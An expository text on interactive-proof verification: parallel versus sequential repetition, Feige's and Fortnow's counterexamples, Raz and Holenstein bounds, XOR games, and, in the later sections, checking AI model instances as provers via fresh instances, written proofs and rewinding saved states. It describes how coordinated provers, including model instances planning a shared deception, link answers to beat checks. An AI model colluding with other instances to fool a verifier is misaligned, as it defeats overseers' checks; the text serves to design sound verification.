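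The benefit appears when the copies run together. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia, 2021) analyses the safes attack with a stopping probability of 1/r, which is 1/2 for this two-round protocol. About half of the copies stop in the first round. This does not hurt the attack, because the cheat can make up the missing safes itself. But if even one copy stops in the second round, the cheat can no longer open that copy's safe, which it has used in all the other copies, so they reject. A given copy stops in the second round with probability 1/4, so the chance that none of the n copies does is (3/4)ⁿ, or about 1 in 100,000 for 40 copies. The attack needs this to happen, and the bits must also add up.

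This defeats only one attack, whereas Haitner's theorem covers all of them. His proof uses the same single-run cheat as before, which must test how the conversation might continue without knowing the real verifier's secrets. It now tests only continuations in which the real verifier stops immediately, because then there is nothing left to guess. This test could mislead if the n-copy prover's success depended heavily on the real verifier's copy continuing. But with many copies, some stop by chance in almost every execution, so a prover that failed whenever any of a large group of copies stopped would rarely succeed. The test is therefore reliable for most choices of copy.

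Random stopping requires more copies. If the original error is 1 − ε, then, ignoring constant factors, Haitner's bound on the error of n copies was (1 − ε)^(εn/r⁴), and Berman and colleagues improved it to (1 − ε)^(n/r). They also built a protocol for which random stopping does no better than this, so the method can't avoid needing about r times as many copies.

For a five-round protocol with v = 0.9, the ideal number of copies for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is 264. The original bound requires about 1.65 million and the improved one about 1,320, again ignoring constants, which makes the method far more usable. The verifier still sends several times as many messages as it would with sequential repetition, but it finishes in five rounds instead of 1,320.

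### Encrypting the verifier's messages

Chung and Liu proposed another repair in 2010. It uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets someone compute on encrypted data they cannot read. The verifier encrypts each message, the honest prover computes its reply under encryption, and the verifier decrypts the result. A prover cannot tell the verifier's ciphertexts from encryptions of zero, which it could make itself, so the other copies no longer give it anything useful. In the safes attack, the cheat would receive copy 2's safe encrypted under copy 2's key. It could not pass it on in copy 1, where the verifier decrypts replies with a different key.

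This repair restores the ideal rate. Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*, prove that n encrypted copies have error at most vⁿ plus a negligible amount, even if the prover has a quantum computer. Huang and Kalai had left open whether any such result held for protocols with secret coins and more than three messages. If the verifier accepts when at least t copies do, the bound is the same coin-tossing probability as for independent copies, plus a negligible amount. Unlike the bound for random stopping, this one does not get worse with the number of rounds, and it is tighter than earlier bounds for classical provers.

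The extra work falls mainly on the prover, which has to carry out its whole computation under encryption. Berman and colleagues call the method "highly impractical" for this reason. The method also requires access to the prover's program, so a verifier cannot use it if it can only send the prover questions. Random stopping works in that case because it changes only the verifier's behaviour.

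## How two provers cheat across parallel copies

With two separated provers, Alice and Bob, parallel repetition can fail to reduce the error even when the protocol uses no cryptography. Feige (1991) gave a simple example in *On the Success Probability of the Two Provers in One-Round Proof Systems*.

- The verifier tosses two fair coins. It sends one result, a bit x, to Alice and the other, a bit y, to Bob.
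- Each prover replies with a name and a bit, such as "Bob, 1".
- They win if their replies are the same and also true. If both say "Bob, 1", they win when Bob really received a 1.

Each prover knows only its own bit, so if they agree to answer about Alice's bit, Bob has to guess it, and vice versa.

The provers can win half the time by always replying "Alice, 0". *Feige’s Noninteractive Agreement (NA) 2P1R game*, a note for a university course, proves that they can't do better. A win requires both provers to make the same true statement, so one of them must at least sometimes name itself. Suppose that Alice does this when she receives a 0, and says "Alice, 0". (The other cases work in the same way.) Now take either value of Bob's bit and look at his planned reply:

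- If he says "Alice, 0", they lose whenever Alice received a 1.
- If he says anything else, they lose whenever Alice received a 0, because their replies differ.

They therefore lose at least half the time whichever bit Bob receives, and the value of the game is exactly 1/2.

Even honest provers cannot win this game every time, so it does not yet test a claim. The verifier can turn it into a check with perfect completeness by also accepting if both provers send a valid written proof. Honest provers with a true claim then always pass. Provers with a false claim have no valid proof to send, so they must play the game, and the soundness error is 1/2. The check is artificial, but it shows that perfect completeness does not prevent the cheating across parallel copies described next.

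### The strategy for two copies

Suppose the verifier runs two copies in parallel. Alice receives the bits x₁ and x₂, Bob receives y₁ and y₂, and all four are independent. If the provers play each copy separately, they win both with probability 1/4. They can do better with this plan:

- In copy 1, both name Alice. She states her first bit, x₁, which is true. Bob states his *second* bit, y₂, as a guess at hers.
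- In copy 2, both name Bob. He states his second bit, y₂, which is true. Alice states her *first* bit, x₁, as a guess at his.

Each prover states the same bit in both copies, and neither uses its other bit. Only four cases matter.

| Alice's first bit | Bob's second bit | Replies in copy 1 | Replies in copy 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both say "Alice, 0" | Both say "Bob, 0" | Win both |
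| 0 | 1 | Bob wrongly says "Alice, 1" | Alice wrongly says "Bob, 0" | Lose both |
| 1 | 0 | Bob wrongly says "Alice, 0" | Alice wrongly says "Bob, 1" | Lose both |
| 1 | 1 | Both say "Alice, 1" | Both say "Bob, 1" | Win both |

The provers win both copies whenever x₁ = y₂, which happens half the time. No strategy can do better, because the provers can win copy 1 alone with probability at most 1/2. Adding the second copy in parallel leaves the error at 1/2, while a second run in sequence would reduce it to 1/4. This strategy can't work in sequence because Bob must reply in run 1 before the verifier has drawn y₂.

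### How the successes coincide

Bob guesses that Alice's first bit equals his second, and Alice guesses that Bob's second bit equals her first. Both are guessing the same equality, so they are either both right or both wrong.

Neither guess is right more often than chance, and the provers still win each copy only half the time, but the linked plan changes how their wins are distributed. When they play the copies separately, they win both with probability 1/4, exactly one with probability 1/2 and neither with probability 1/4. With the linked plan, they win both or neither, each with probability 1/2. They average one win either way. But a verifier that requires them to win both copies rejects them after one loss just as it does after two, so grouping their losses raises their chance of being accepted from 1/4 to 1/2.

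The linked plan requires Bob to guess Alice's bit in one copy and Alice to guess Bob's bit in the other. If the verifier required both provers to name Alice in both copies, Bob would have to guess x₁ and x₂, which are independent of each other and of his own bits. The provers would then win both copies with probability at most 1/4. If the verifier instead required them to name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2, the linked plan would work as before.

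The provers only have to agree on the plan beforehand. They exchange no messages during the game and need no shared randomness or entangled particles. The plan works even though the verifier chooses Alice's and Bob's questions independently. It relies on Bob having his question for copy 2 when he answers copy 1, and on Alice having hers for copy 1 when she answers copy 2. It would fail if a separate pair of provers played each copy.

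### Where the earlier proofs fail

The proof for sequential runs fixes the history h of run 1, then uses the verifier's fresh draw of questions for run 2. Part of this argument still works in parallel. If we fix only the questions in copy 1, for example x₁ = 0 and y₁ = 1, the questions in copy 2 are still random, and the provers win copy 2 with probability 1/2, consistent with the single-run bound.

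The history also includes the answers and the verdict, however, and this is where the proof fails. Bob's answer in copy 1 states his bit from copy 2. If we fix that answer as "Alice, 0", we also fix y₂ = 0. Given that the provers won copy 1, Alice's first bit must be 0 too, so her guess in copy 2 is certain to be right. Hence

Pr[W₂ | W₁] = 1,

where W₁ and W₂ are the events that the provers win copies 1 and 2. The proof needs this probability to be at most 1/2.

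Alice never learns Bob's bit y₂, and when she replies, it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 as far as she can tell. But in the cases where the provers win copy 1, y₂ always equals x₁. The single-run bound assumes that Bob's bit is independent of everything Alice knows, so it doesn't apply to those cases.

The game-tree proof for one prover gives no useful bound for Feige's game either, because a single prover that saw both x and y could win every time by stating Alice's bit in both replies.

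Separating the provers changes the order of the calculation. For a single prover, the value of a one-round game is

average over question pairs of (the best replies to that pair).

For two provers it is

best over pairs of plans of (the average result over question pairs).

Two provers must choose their strategies before they see the questions. When they play two copies in parallel, each prover's answer in one copy can depend on its question in the other, so their best chance of winning both copies can exceed the product of their best chances of winning each one alone.

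In Feige's game, Alice has four possible replies to either value of the bit she receives, so she has 4² = 16 plans for a single copy. For two copies, she has 16 possible pairs of replies to each of four pairs of bits, which gives 16⁴ = 65,536 plans. Only 16 × 16 = 256 of these treat the copies separately. The vⁿ bound holds when both provers treat the copies separately, which the linked plan does not do.

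### More than two copies

The provers can use the same trick on any even number of copies by pairing them up. They win each pair with probability 1/2, so they win k copies with probability at least 2^(−k/2). O'Donnell and Chen (2005) report in *Label Cover and 2-Prover 1-Round Game* that Feige proved the provers can't do better. Forty parallel copies therefore have an error of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the verifier needs 80 copies to reach the 2⁻⁴⁰ that 40 sequential runs would give.

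Adding a third copy must bring the error below 1/2. *Two Prover Protocols* (Feige and Kilian, 1994) cites earlier work showing that three copies always have a lower value than one if every combination of questions can occur, as it can in Feige's game. The provers can still win at least 1/4 of the time by linking two copies and playing the third separately, compared with 1/8 when the copies are played in sequence.

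Accepting when the provers win enough copies does not remove the problem. Suppose the verifier runs 40 copies and accepts if the provers win at least 30. Provers who play each copy separately succeed with probability about 1 in 900. If they link the copies in pairs, they need to win only 15 of 20 pairs, and their chance rises to about 1 in 48. The single-prover bound for this kind of rule required the chance of winning any particular k copies to be at most vᵏ, which fails in Feige's game even for k = 2.

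### Fortnow's counterexample and the open question

Researchers at first expected the error probabilities of parallel copies to multiply. In 1988, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser claimed in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a single round with two provers could replace any single-prover interactive proof, and that two rounds with three provers could replace any multi-prover proof. They used parallel repetition to reduce the error of certain protocols, assuming that the copies would behave independently, as they do with one prover, as long as the provers could not use the protocol to communicate.

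A later version of the paper withdrew the argument and called the assumption "fallacious". Other researchers later proved stronger results about reducing rounds, but their proofs relied on special properties of one protocol, so they did not show that parallel repetition works in general.

Fortnow had found a counterexample, which first appeared in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The verifier sends each prover a random bit, and each prover sends back a bit. A prover's *final bit* is 1 if it received a 1, and otherwise it is the bit it sent back. The provers win if their final bits differ, so they can't win if both receive a 1.

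The value of this game is 1/2. For two copies, the provers can use the following plan. A prover that receives two 0s answers 0 in both copies, and otherwise it answers 1 in both. Each prover then has the same final bit in copy 1 as in copy 2, so they win both copies or neither. They win when exactly one of them received two 0s, which has probability

2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

If the provers played the two copies independently, they would win both only 1/4 of the time. Unlike in Feige's game, they have to accept a lower chance of winning each copy to make their wins coincide. With this plan they win each copy 3/8 of the time, whereas they could win 1/2 of the time if they played that copy alone.

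Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition* describes a version of the game in which the verifier never sends a 1 to both provers, and the other three pairs of bits are equally likely. The value of this game is 2/3. To prove this, let p be the probability that Alice answers 0 after receiving a 0, and let q be the corresponding probability for Bob.

| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
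| 0 | 1 | p |
| 1 | 0 | q |
| 0 | 0 | at most (1 − p) + (1 − q) |

These three chances add up to at most 2, so their average is at most 2/3. The provers reach 2/3 by always answering 0. The proof requires only that each prover's chance of answering 0 does not depend on the other's question, so it also covers entangled provers, who can beat ordinary ones in the CHSH game but do no better than ordinary ones here.

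With two copies, each prover can answer each copy with the bit it received in the other. This gives the same final bits as Fortnow's plan. The provers win both copies with probability 2/3, so the second copy again does not reduce the error.

Holenstein's version also shows that 3/8 is the best the provers can do in two copies of Fortnow's original game. The hopeless pair of bits is absent with probability 3/4 in one copy and 9/16 in two. When it is absent, the provers are in effect playing Holenstein's version, which they win with probability at most 2/3 in one copy or two. Their best chances are therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for one copy and 9/16 × 2/3 = 3/8 for two. The error falls only because the hopeless pair is more likely to appear in two copies than in one.

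The same pair limits the error of n copies to (3/4)ⁿ. The error in Fortnow's game therefore falls more slowly than vⁿ, but still exponentially. Fortnow and colleagues could not find a game whose error doesn't fall exponentially, nor could they prove that every game's error does. They left this as an open question about a protocol run m times in parallel: "is the error necessarily exponentially small in m?"

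In 1994, Feige and Kilian still called the effect of parallel repetition on the error an "outstanding open problem". Verbitsky had already shown that enough copies bring the error of any game with value below 1 arbitrarily close to zero, but his proof gave no usable estimate of how many copies that takes. According to Raz's *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, Feige and Lovász had conjectured that the error always falls exponentially. Raz proved this in 1995, though with a rate that can be much slower than vⁿ.

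## How many parallel copies replace a sequential run

For a single prover with unlimited computing power, one parallel copy replaces one sequential run, but Feige's game needs two copies per run. For any two-prover game with value below 1, Raz's theorem guarantees that a fixed number of copies per run is enough, though this number depends on the game and can be far larger than two.

### The general guarantee

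Holenstein shortened Raz's proof and gave an explicit bound. If a two-prover game has value v, the provers win all n parallel copies with probability at most

(1 − (1 − v)³ / 6000)^(n/L), where L = log₂(|A| × |B|).

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of answers that the two provers can choose from, so L is the combined length of their answers in bits. If both answer yes or no, L is 2. The number of possible questions does not matter.

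The proof shows that if the provers have won some m of the copies, there is another copy that they win with probability only slightly above v. Their chance can exceed v for two reasons. First, the m wins are more likely for some questions than for others, so the wins carry information about the questions in the remaining copies. Second, the answers in the m copies can carry such information, as Bob's answer does in Feige's game, but only as much as their length allows. Averaged over the copies, the two effects raise the provers' chance by at most roughly √(mL/n).

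This is small compared with 1 − v as long as m is at most about (1 − v)²n/L. Each of these m copies then multiplies the error by about 1 − (1 − v)/2 or less. Together they give an exponent proportional to (1 − v)³n/L, which explains the cube and the division by L. Holenstein did not know whether a power smaller than 3 would suffice. Raz reports in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* that the power in the original proof was 32.

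The table applies the bound to games with yes-or-no answers and a target error of 2⁻⁴⁰.

| Value v | Sequential runs | Parallel copies guaranteed to be enough | Copies per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 2.7 million | 67,000 |
| 7/9 (the triangle game) | 111 | 30 million | 270,000 |
| 0.9 | 264 | 333 million | 1.3 million |
| 0.99 | 2,759 | 333 billion | 121 million |

The number of parallel copies needed to replace each sequential run grows roughly as 1/(1 − v)², where 1 − v is the chance that a single run catches a cheat. If that chance is ten times smaller, the verifier needs ten times as many sequential runs, but about a thousand times as many parallel copies, for the same guarantee.

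### Why the guarantee is so far from the known attack

These figures are upper limits, and the true number can be much smaller. In Feige's game, v is 1/2 and each prover has four possible replies, so L is 4. Holenstein's bound falls to 2⁻⁴⁰ only at about 5.3 million copies, while the pairing strategy shows only that the verifier needs at least 80.

Feige proved that 80 copies are also enough, and a short argument shows why. The provers win only if they give identical replies, so consider one complete reply r to all n copies that names Alice in s copies and Bob in the other n − s. Let α be the probability that Alice gives this reply and its values for her bits are all correct, and let β be the corresponding probability for Bob. The reply gives values for s of Alice's bits and n − s of Bob's, so α is at most 2⁻ˢ and β is at most 2^−(n−s). Their product is at most 2⁻ⁿ, whichever prover the reply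 names in each copy.

Alice's and Bob's questions are independent, so the chance of winning all n copies is the sum of αβ over all replies, and

Σ αβ ≤ 2^(−n/2) × Σ √(αβ) ≤ 2^(−n/2).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the α's and the β's each sum to at most 1. The pairing strategy achieves this bound whenever n is even.

Most of the gap between 80 and 5.3 million comes from the constant 6000, which Holenstein did not try to optimise. Without it, the formula would give about 830 copies. The rest comes from the cube and the answer length. The theorem has to cover every game with the same value and answer length, including games that behave much worse than Feige's, while the short proof above uses the rules of one game.

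### A game that needs many more copies

Researchers hoped to prove a *strong* parallel repetition theorem, in which 1 − v would appear to the first power, as it does in sequential repetition. Raz showed that no such theorem holds for all games. His counterexample, the odd-cycle game, extends the triangle game to longer odd cycles.

The ring has an odd number of points, m. The provers claim to have coloured the points red and blue so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible on an odd ring. The verifier asks the first prover about a random point. Half the time it asks the second prover about the same point and expects the same colour. Otherwise it asks the second prover about one of the point's two neighbours and expects a different colour.

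Any colouring has at least one bad edge, meaning two neighbours with the same colour. If there is just one, the provers lose only when the verifier asks about it, which has probability 1/(2m). The value of the game is therefore 1 − 1/(2m). For a ring of 101 points, about 140 sequential runs halve the provers' chance of passing.

When the copies run in parallel, the provers don't have to fix the bad edges in advance. Each prover knows that the other's point is the same as its own or next to it, so both would like the bad edge to be on the far side of the ring. They have to pick the same bad edge in every copy without communicating, which they do like this:

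1. Before the game, the provers agree on a long random list. Each entry contains one edge for every copy, and a random number between 0 and 1.
2. After receiving its points, each prover assigns a probability to each entry's set of edges. Sets with edges far from its points get higher probabilities.
3. Each prover takes the first entry whose random number is below the probability it assigned. It uses those edges as the bad edges and colours the rings accordingly.

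The provers' points are so close together that their probabilities are nearly the same, and the provers usually take the same entry. When they do, they almost certainly win every copy. Holenstein's proof of Raz's theorem uses the same method to choose a common random object without communication.

Each copy adds on the order of 1/m² to the squared distance between the provers' probability distributions, so the chance that they choose different entries is on the order of √n/m. If they played the copies separately, they would lose at least one with probability about n/(2m), which is much larger when there are many copies. As in Feige's game, linking the copies concentrates the losses in fewer executions.

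The number of parallel copies needed to halve the provers' chance of winning therefore grows in proportion to m². For a ring of 101 points, the number is of order 101², or 10,201, but Raz leaves the constant open. Calculating the constant for a version of the strategy that Kindler and Wigderson suggested shows that the provers can win about 240 copies at once half the time. A theorem by Cleve and colleagues gives an upper limit on the number needed. In games where only the sum of two one-bit answers matters, entangled provers' chance of winning n copies is exactly the nth power of their chance of winning one. Applied to this ring, the theorem shows that about 5,700 copies are enough, even against entangled provers.

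A ring of 101 points needs between about 240 and 5,700 parallel copies, compared with 140 sequential runs. A ring ten times as long needs ten times as many sequential runs but about a hundred times as many parallel copies. Before this example, Raz knew of no game with one-bit answers in which linking copies helped the provers by more than a factor of two.

### Answer length and better rates

No formula for the number of copies that depends only on v can be right for all games, so a general bound like Holenstein's must also depend on the answer length L. Feige and Verbitsky constructed games with value at most 3/4 in which the provers can still win on the order of log s / log log s parallel copies with probability at least 1/8, where s is the number of possible answers. This number of copies grows without limit as the answers get longer, while eight sequential runs bring the error below 1/8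 whatever the answer length. As Holenstein notes, the construction also means that the dependence on answer length in Raz's theorem is close to the best possible.

A verifier can improve its guarantee by asking for short answers. If two language models each reply with 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, their answers total about 3,300 bits, and the guarantee requires roughly 1,700 times as many copies as it would for yes-or-no answers.

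For *projection games*, the number of copies needed does not depend on the answer length at all. In these games, once the verifier has chosen the questions, one prover's answer leaves the other prover at most one acceptable answer. Feige's game and the odd-cycle game both have this property. Rao (2010), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, proved that the provers win n copies with probability at most

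(1 − ε/2)^(αεn), where ε = 1 − v.

Here α is a positive constant, the same for every projection game, though Rao does not give its size. For small ε the exponent is proportional to ε² instead of ε³. The odd-cycle game shows that ε² is the best possible power, even for projection games.

Moshkovitz, in *Parallel Repetition From Fortification*, lists two cases with still better rates:

- **Games with a small value.** Dinur and Steurer proved a bound of (2√v)ⁿ for projection games, which is useful when v is below 1/4. With v = 0.01, it guarantees an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ from 18 parallel copies, compared with seven sequential runs. With v = 0.0001, the numbers are eight and four.
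- **Games with well-connected questions.** Draw a line between two questions whenever the verifier might ask them together. If the resulting graph is an *expander*, in which no large group of questions is nearly cut off from the rest, then a constant number of copies per run is enough, even when v is close to 1. Raz and Rosen proved this for projection games. A long ring is far from being an expander, because cutting two edges separates one half from the other.

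Rao also covers verifiers that require the provers to win only a certain fraction of the copies, rather than all of them. In any two-prover game, for any fixed δ > 0, the chance that the provers win more than a v + δ fraction of the copies falls exponentially with n. In the CHSH game, for example, a verifier that runs many copies in parallel and requires 80% wins can tell entangled provers from classical ones, even if the classical provers coordinate their answers across copies.

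These theorems assume that the provers do not communicate after receiving their questions, but the error still falls exponentially if they exchange a little information. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) identifies how much they can exchange before the error stops falling exponentially. If they can send each other all their questions, they may be able to win every copy.

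A verifier can also alter the game before repeating it. In *fortification*, it hides each real question in a set of related questions and asks for answers to all of them. Moshkovitz showed that the value of n copies of a suitably fortified projection game is at most vⁿ plus a small error. In *anchoring*, which Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen developed for entangled provers, the verifier sometimes replaces a question with a dummy and then accepts any answers in that copy.

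*Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games* extends the bound for anchored games to the original games, showing that the error falls exponentially even without the dummy questions. Song (2026) gives an explicit rate in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*. The rate has the same cubic form as Holenstein's, but v is now the highest probability of winning for entangled provers.

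### Three or more provers

Much less is known about parallel repetition with three or more provers. An example in *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (Mittal, 2025) shows that three provers can cancel the benefit of repetition over more copies than the two provers in Feige's game can. The verifier sends a 1 to one of the three provers at random and a 0 to the other two, who must answer with different bits. If each prover has a fixed answer to 0, at least two of the three answers are the same, and the provers lose when those two receive the 0s, so the value is 2/3. Feige showed that the value of three parallel copies is also 2/3, whereas three sequential runs reduce it to 8/27.

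For general games, the best known bound still comes from Verbitsky's result that the error tends to zero. This bound is extremely weak because it involves functions that grow even more slowly than log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to bring it down to 1. In base 2, log* n is only 5 for a number with almost 20,000 digits. The bound therefore gives the verifier no useful assurance for any practical number of copies.

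*An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues, 2025) proves a better bound for a large class of games and lists the known rates for others. The table includes a newer result for XOR games, and exponential decay has now been proved for all of them.

| Type of game | Proven decay of the error over n copies |
|---|---|
| XOR games with any number of provers | Exponential |
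| Games in which the verifier's question sets are all linked by steps that change one prover's question | Exponential |
| Three-prover games with two possible questions per prover | At least as fast as 1/nᶜ, for some c > 0 |
| Three-prover games in which the possible question pairs for any two provers form a connected graph | At least as fast as 1/(log log … log n), with a fixed number of logarithms |
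| All games with value below 1 | Tends to zero, with an extremely weak bound |

The difference between these classes can depend on how many question combinations the verifier uses. Suppose the verifier picks a clause from a random list of logical clauses, each with three of d variables, and asks each of three provers for the value of one variable in it. If the list is long compared with d, the value of a single copy is close to 7/8. Bhangale and colleagues explain that exponential decay follows from earlier work if the number of clauses is well above d² log d. Their theorem applies with only somewhat more than d log d clauses, but it gives the much slower rate with repeated logarithms.

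In an *XOR game*, each prover answers with a bit, and the verifier accepts if the parity of the bits' sum matches a target that depends on the questions. A well-known example is the GHZ game, named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. The verifier picks 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability and sends one bit to each of three provers. The sum of their answers must be even if the questions were 000 and odd otherwise.

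The provers cannot satisfy all four requirements. The sum of the four totals must be even, because it includes each prover's answer to 0 twice and its answer to 1 twice. But the rules require one even total and three odd ones, whose sum is odd. The provers can satisfy three of the requirements, so the value is 3/4.

In *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (October 2026), Braverman and Minzer proved that the error of every XOR game with value below 1 falls exponentially with the number of copies, for any number of provers and any distribution of questions. Their method turns a contradiction like the one above into a chain of inequalities that also holds for n copies. The GHZ game needs an extra step because its requirements can be met using answers that the provers aren't permitted to give. Suppose an even total is written as 1 and an odd total as −1, and the answers are multiplied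 instead of added. The product is then always right if each prover that receives a 1 answers with the imaginary number i and the others answer 1. Braverman and Minzer rule out such solutions by first converting the game into one with twice as many provers.

The rate in their theorem depends on the game, and they give no simple formula for it, so a verifier cannot use the theorem to work out how many copies to run. The theorem also does not cover other kinds of games. *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness* (2026) calls the general question "wide open, even for 3-player games", and nobody had settled it by early December 2026.

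A verifier can avoid this problem by using a two-prover protocol, to which Raz's theorem applies, or by doing the runs in sequence.

### Blocks of copies under a round budget

A verifier that cannot afford a full sequence of runs can combine the two orders. It runs a block of b copies in parallel, waits for all of them to end, and then starts another block with fresh questions. The proof for sequential repetition applies if each block takes the place of a single run. After K blocks the error is therefore at most

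(value of b copies)^K.

If the basic protocol takes r rounds, so does each block. A budget of 25 rounds therefore allows five blocks of a five-round protocol.

With five blocks and a target error of 2⁻⁴⁰, each block must have an error of at most 2⁻⁸. That takes eight parallel copies for a single prover with v = 1/2, and 16 for Feige's game. The next table compares other schedules for one-round protocols with the same target.

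| Rounds (K) | Error needed per block | Copies per block, one prover with v = 1/2 | Copies per block, Feige's game | Total copies, Feige's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 2⁻⁸ | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 2⁻⁴ | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

With a single prover, every schedule takes 40 copies in total, so adding rounds doesn't reduce the number of copies. In Feige's game, two copies run in parallel have the same error as one. Running the game in blocks of two therefore takes 40 rounds and 80 copies to reach the error that 40 copies reach when run one at a time.

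Blocks of different sizes can require slightly fewer copies than equal blocks. Four single runs of Feige's game followed by a block of 72 copies have an error of 2⁻⁴ × 2⁻³⁶ = 2⁻⁴⁰. This meets the target in five rounds with 76 copies, whereas equal blocks need 80.

Equal blocks have another advantage if the verifier stops at the first failed block. Cheating provers pass a block of 16 with probability at most 1/256, so the verifier runs only slightly more than 16 copies against them on average. If it sent all the copies in one batch, it would run 80 every time.

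In the odd-cycle game, doubling the number of rounds halves the total number of copies the verifier needs, until each block contains only a few. As long as a block of b copies is unlikely to catch the provers, its chance of doing so is of order √b/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the verifier splits N copies equally among K blocks, one per round, the chance that some block catches the provers is of order √(KN)/m. Keeping this chance constant requires KN to be of order m².

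These schedules rely on knowing how the particular game behaves. Suppose the verifier knows only that v is 1/2 and L is 4, and has 39 rounds instead of the 40 it would need for single runs. It can make 38 single runs and use the last round for a block with an error of at most 1/4. Four copies would be enough for this block in Feige's game, but a verifier that has to rely on Holenstein's bound needs about 266,000.

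## Fresh instances and rewound provers

Provers can link their answers across copies only if at least one of them has seen questions from more than one copy. A verifier with enough provers can prevent this by giving each copy its own pair. In a 2000 paper in the *SIAM Journal on Computing*, Feige and Kilian noted that the errors of n copies multiply if the verifier uses either n rounds or n fresh pairs of provers. AI models make the second method practical, because anyone with a model's weights can start another instance.

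### One pair for each copy

Suppose n pairs of provers play n copies at the same time, and each prover sees only its own question. Once the provers have fixed their plans, the result of copy i depends only on the questions xᵢ and yᵢ. The verifier draws the questions for each copy independently, so the results are independent too, and

Pr[all n pairs win] = Pr[pair 1 wins] × … × Pr[pair n wins] ≤ vⁿ.

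Forty fresh pairs of provers, each playing one copy of Feige's game, have an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ after a single round, while one pair playing all 40 copies has an error of 2⁻²⁰.

All 2n provers may have planned the deception together and agreed on different answers for different pairs, but each pair still wins with probability at most v. They may also share a string s of random bits. The pairs can use s to make their wins coincide, for example by all playing well for some values of s and all playing badly for others, but no value of s raises any pair's probability of winning above v.

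Identical model weights don't help the cheaters either, because v is already the success rate of the best possible joint plan. This holds even though instances of the same model may arrive at the same lie without any discussion. A check is unsafe if its v is high to begin with. If a verifier asks a hundred instances the same question and accepts when they all agree, v is 1, because a model that always gives the same false answer passes.

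Fresh instances also stop the locked-safe attack, in which a single prover with limited computing power passes the verifier's messages from one copy to another. An instance in copy 1 never receives the safe from copy 2. For each fixed s, every instance is a limited prover with advice, so the errors multiply if the bound for one copy covers provers with advice.

Honest provers can fail when they are separated. Suppose they claim, truthfully, that the corners of a square can be coloured red and blue so that neighbours differ. There are two such colourings. If two fresh instances each pick one at random, they will pick opposite ones half the time, and then they fail whatever the verifier asks. They would pass ten copies with probability 1/1,024. Both instances therefore have to start from the same plan, such as a saved state in which the model has already chosen its colouring.

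### Answers written down in advance

A verifier can restrict a prover further by making it write down its answers to all possible questions before the verifier chooses any. The verifier then reads a few random positions in the text. Theorists call this a *probabilistically checkable proof*. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner, 2016) explains that multi-prover proofs assume the provers cannot communicate, while written proofs assume no answer depends on earlier questions.

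In the triangle game, the written proof is a list of three colours, and the verifier reads the colours of two different corners. Any list gives at least two corners the same colour, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/3. With two provers, the verifier also had to ask both about the same corner, and the error was 7/9. A written proof has only one entry for each corner, so the verifier doesn't need those questions.

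The verifier can check the same text repeatedly, choosing new random positions each time. Chiesa and colleagues note that t checks reduce the error from v to vᵗ and require t times as many reads. The text doesn't change, so the verifier can read the positions one after another or all at once with the same result. For the triangle, 69 checks bring the error below 2⁻⁴⁰.

Trying to save reads by bundling the questions can make the check worse. Suppose the written proof is a larger table, with one entry for every list of t corners. The verifier picks t random edges of the triangle, then reads just two entries: one for the list of lower-numbered corners and one for the list of higher-numbered corners. A cheat can adapt a strategy that Chiesa and colleagues describe for three-colouring:

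- If a list contains corner 1, its entry gives "red" for every corner in the list.
- Otherwise, its entry gives "blue" for every corner in the list.

The list of higher-numbered corners never contains corner 1, so its entry is all blue. The other entry is all red unless every one of the t edges joins corners 2 and 3. The cheat therefore passes with probability 1 − (1/3)ᵗ, which is 2/3 for one copy, 8/9 for two and almost 1 for ten. Each entry in the larger table contains the answers to t questions, so the answers can be linked again.

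Chiesa and colleagues repair this by rejecting whenever the same position appears in two copies with different answers. In the triangle game, the verifier then accepts only if a single colouring works for all the edges it picked, so it must have left out at least one of the three edges. This happens with probability at most 3 × (2/3)ᵗ, so 72 copies are enough for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The verifier still reads only two entries, but the table would need 3⁷² of them, far too many to write out.

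Even without bundling, a written proof of a large computation is very long, and someone has to store it where the prover can't change it. Cryptographic systems usually make the prover commit to the text with a hash function, but a verifier that controls the prover's machine has another option.

### Restoring a saved state

Guan and colleagues introduced *rewindable interactive proofs*, in which the verifier can save the prover's state at any point and restore it later. In the triangle game, this works as follows:

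1. The model says that it has chosen a colouring, and the verifier saves its state.
2. The verifier asks for the colour of one corner and notes the answer.
3. The verifier restores the saved state and asks for the colour of a different corner.

A model that remembered the first question could answer "red" and then "blue" and pass every time. Rewinding it to a saved state erases the first question from its memory. The answers it would give from that state amount to a list of three colours, even if it never chose a colouring, so its chance of passing is at most 2/3, as with a written proof. The verifier keeps its own memory and can use the first answer to choose its second question.

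Formally, the prover is a function that takes the claim and the list of messages received so far and returns the next reply. Restoring a state means evaluating this function on a different list. The bound on the soundness error covers every such function. If the prover uses random numbers, the saved state must include them so that the prover's replies still depend only on the messages.

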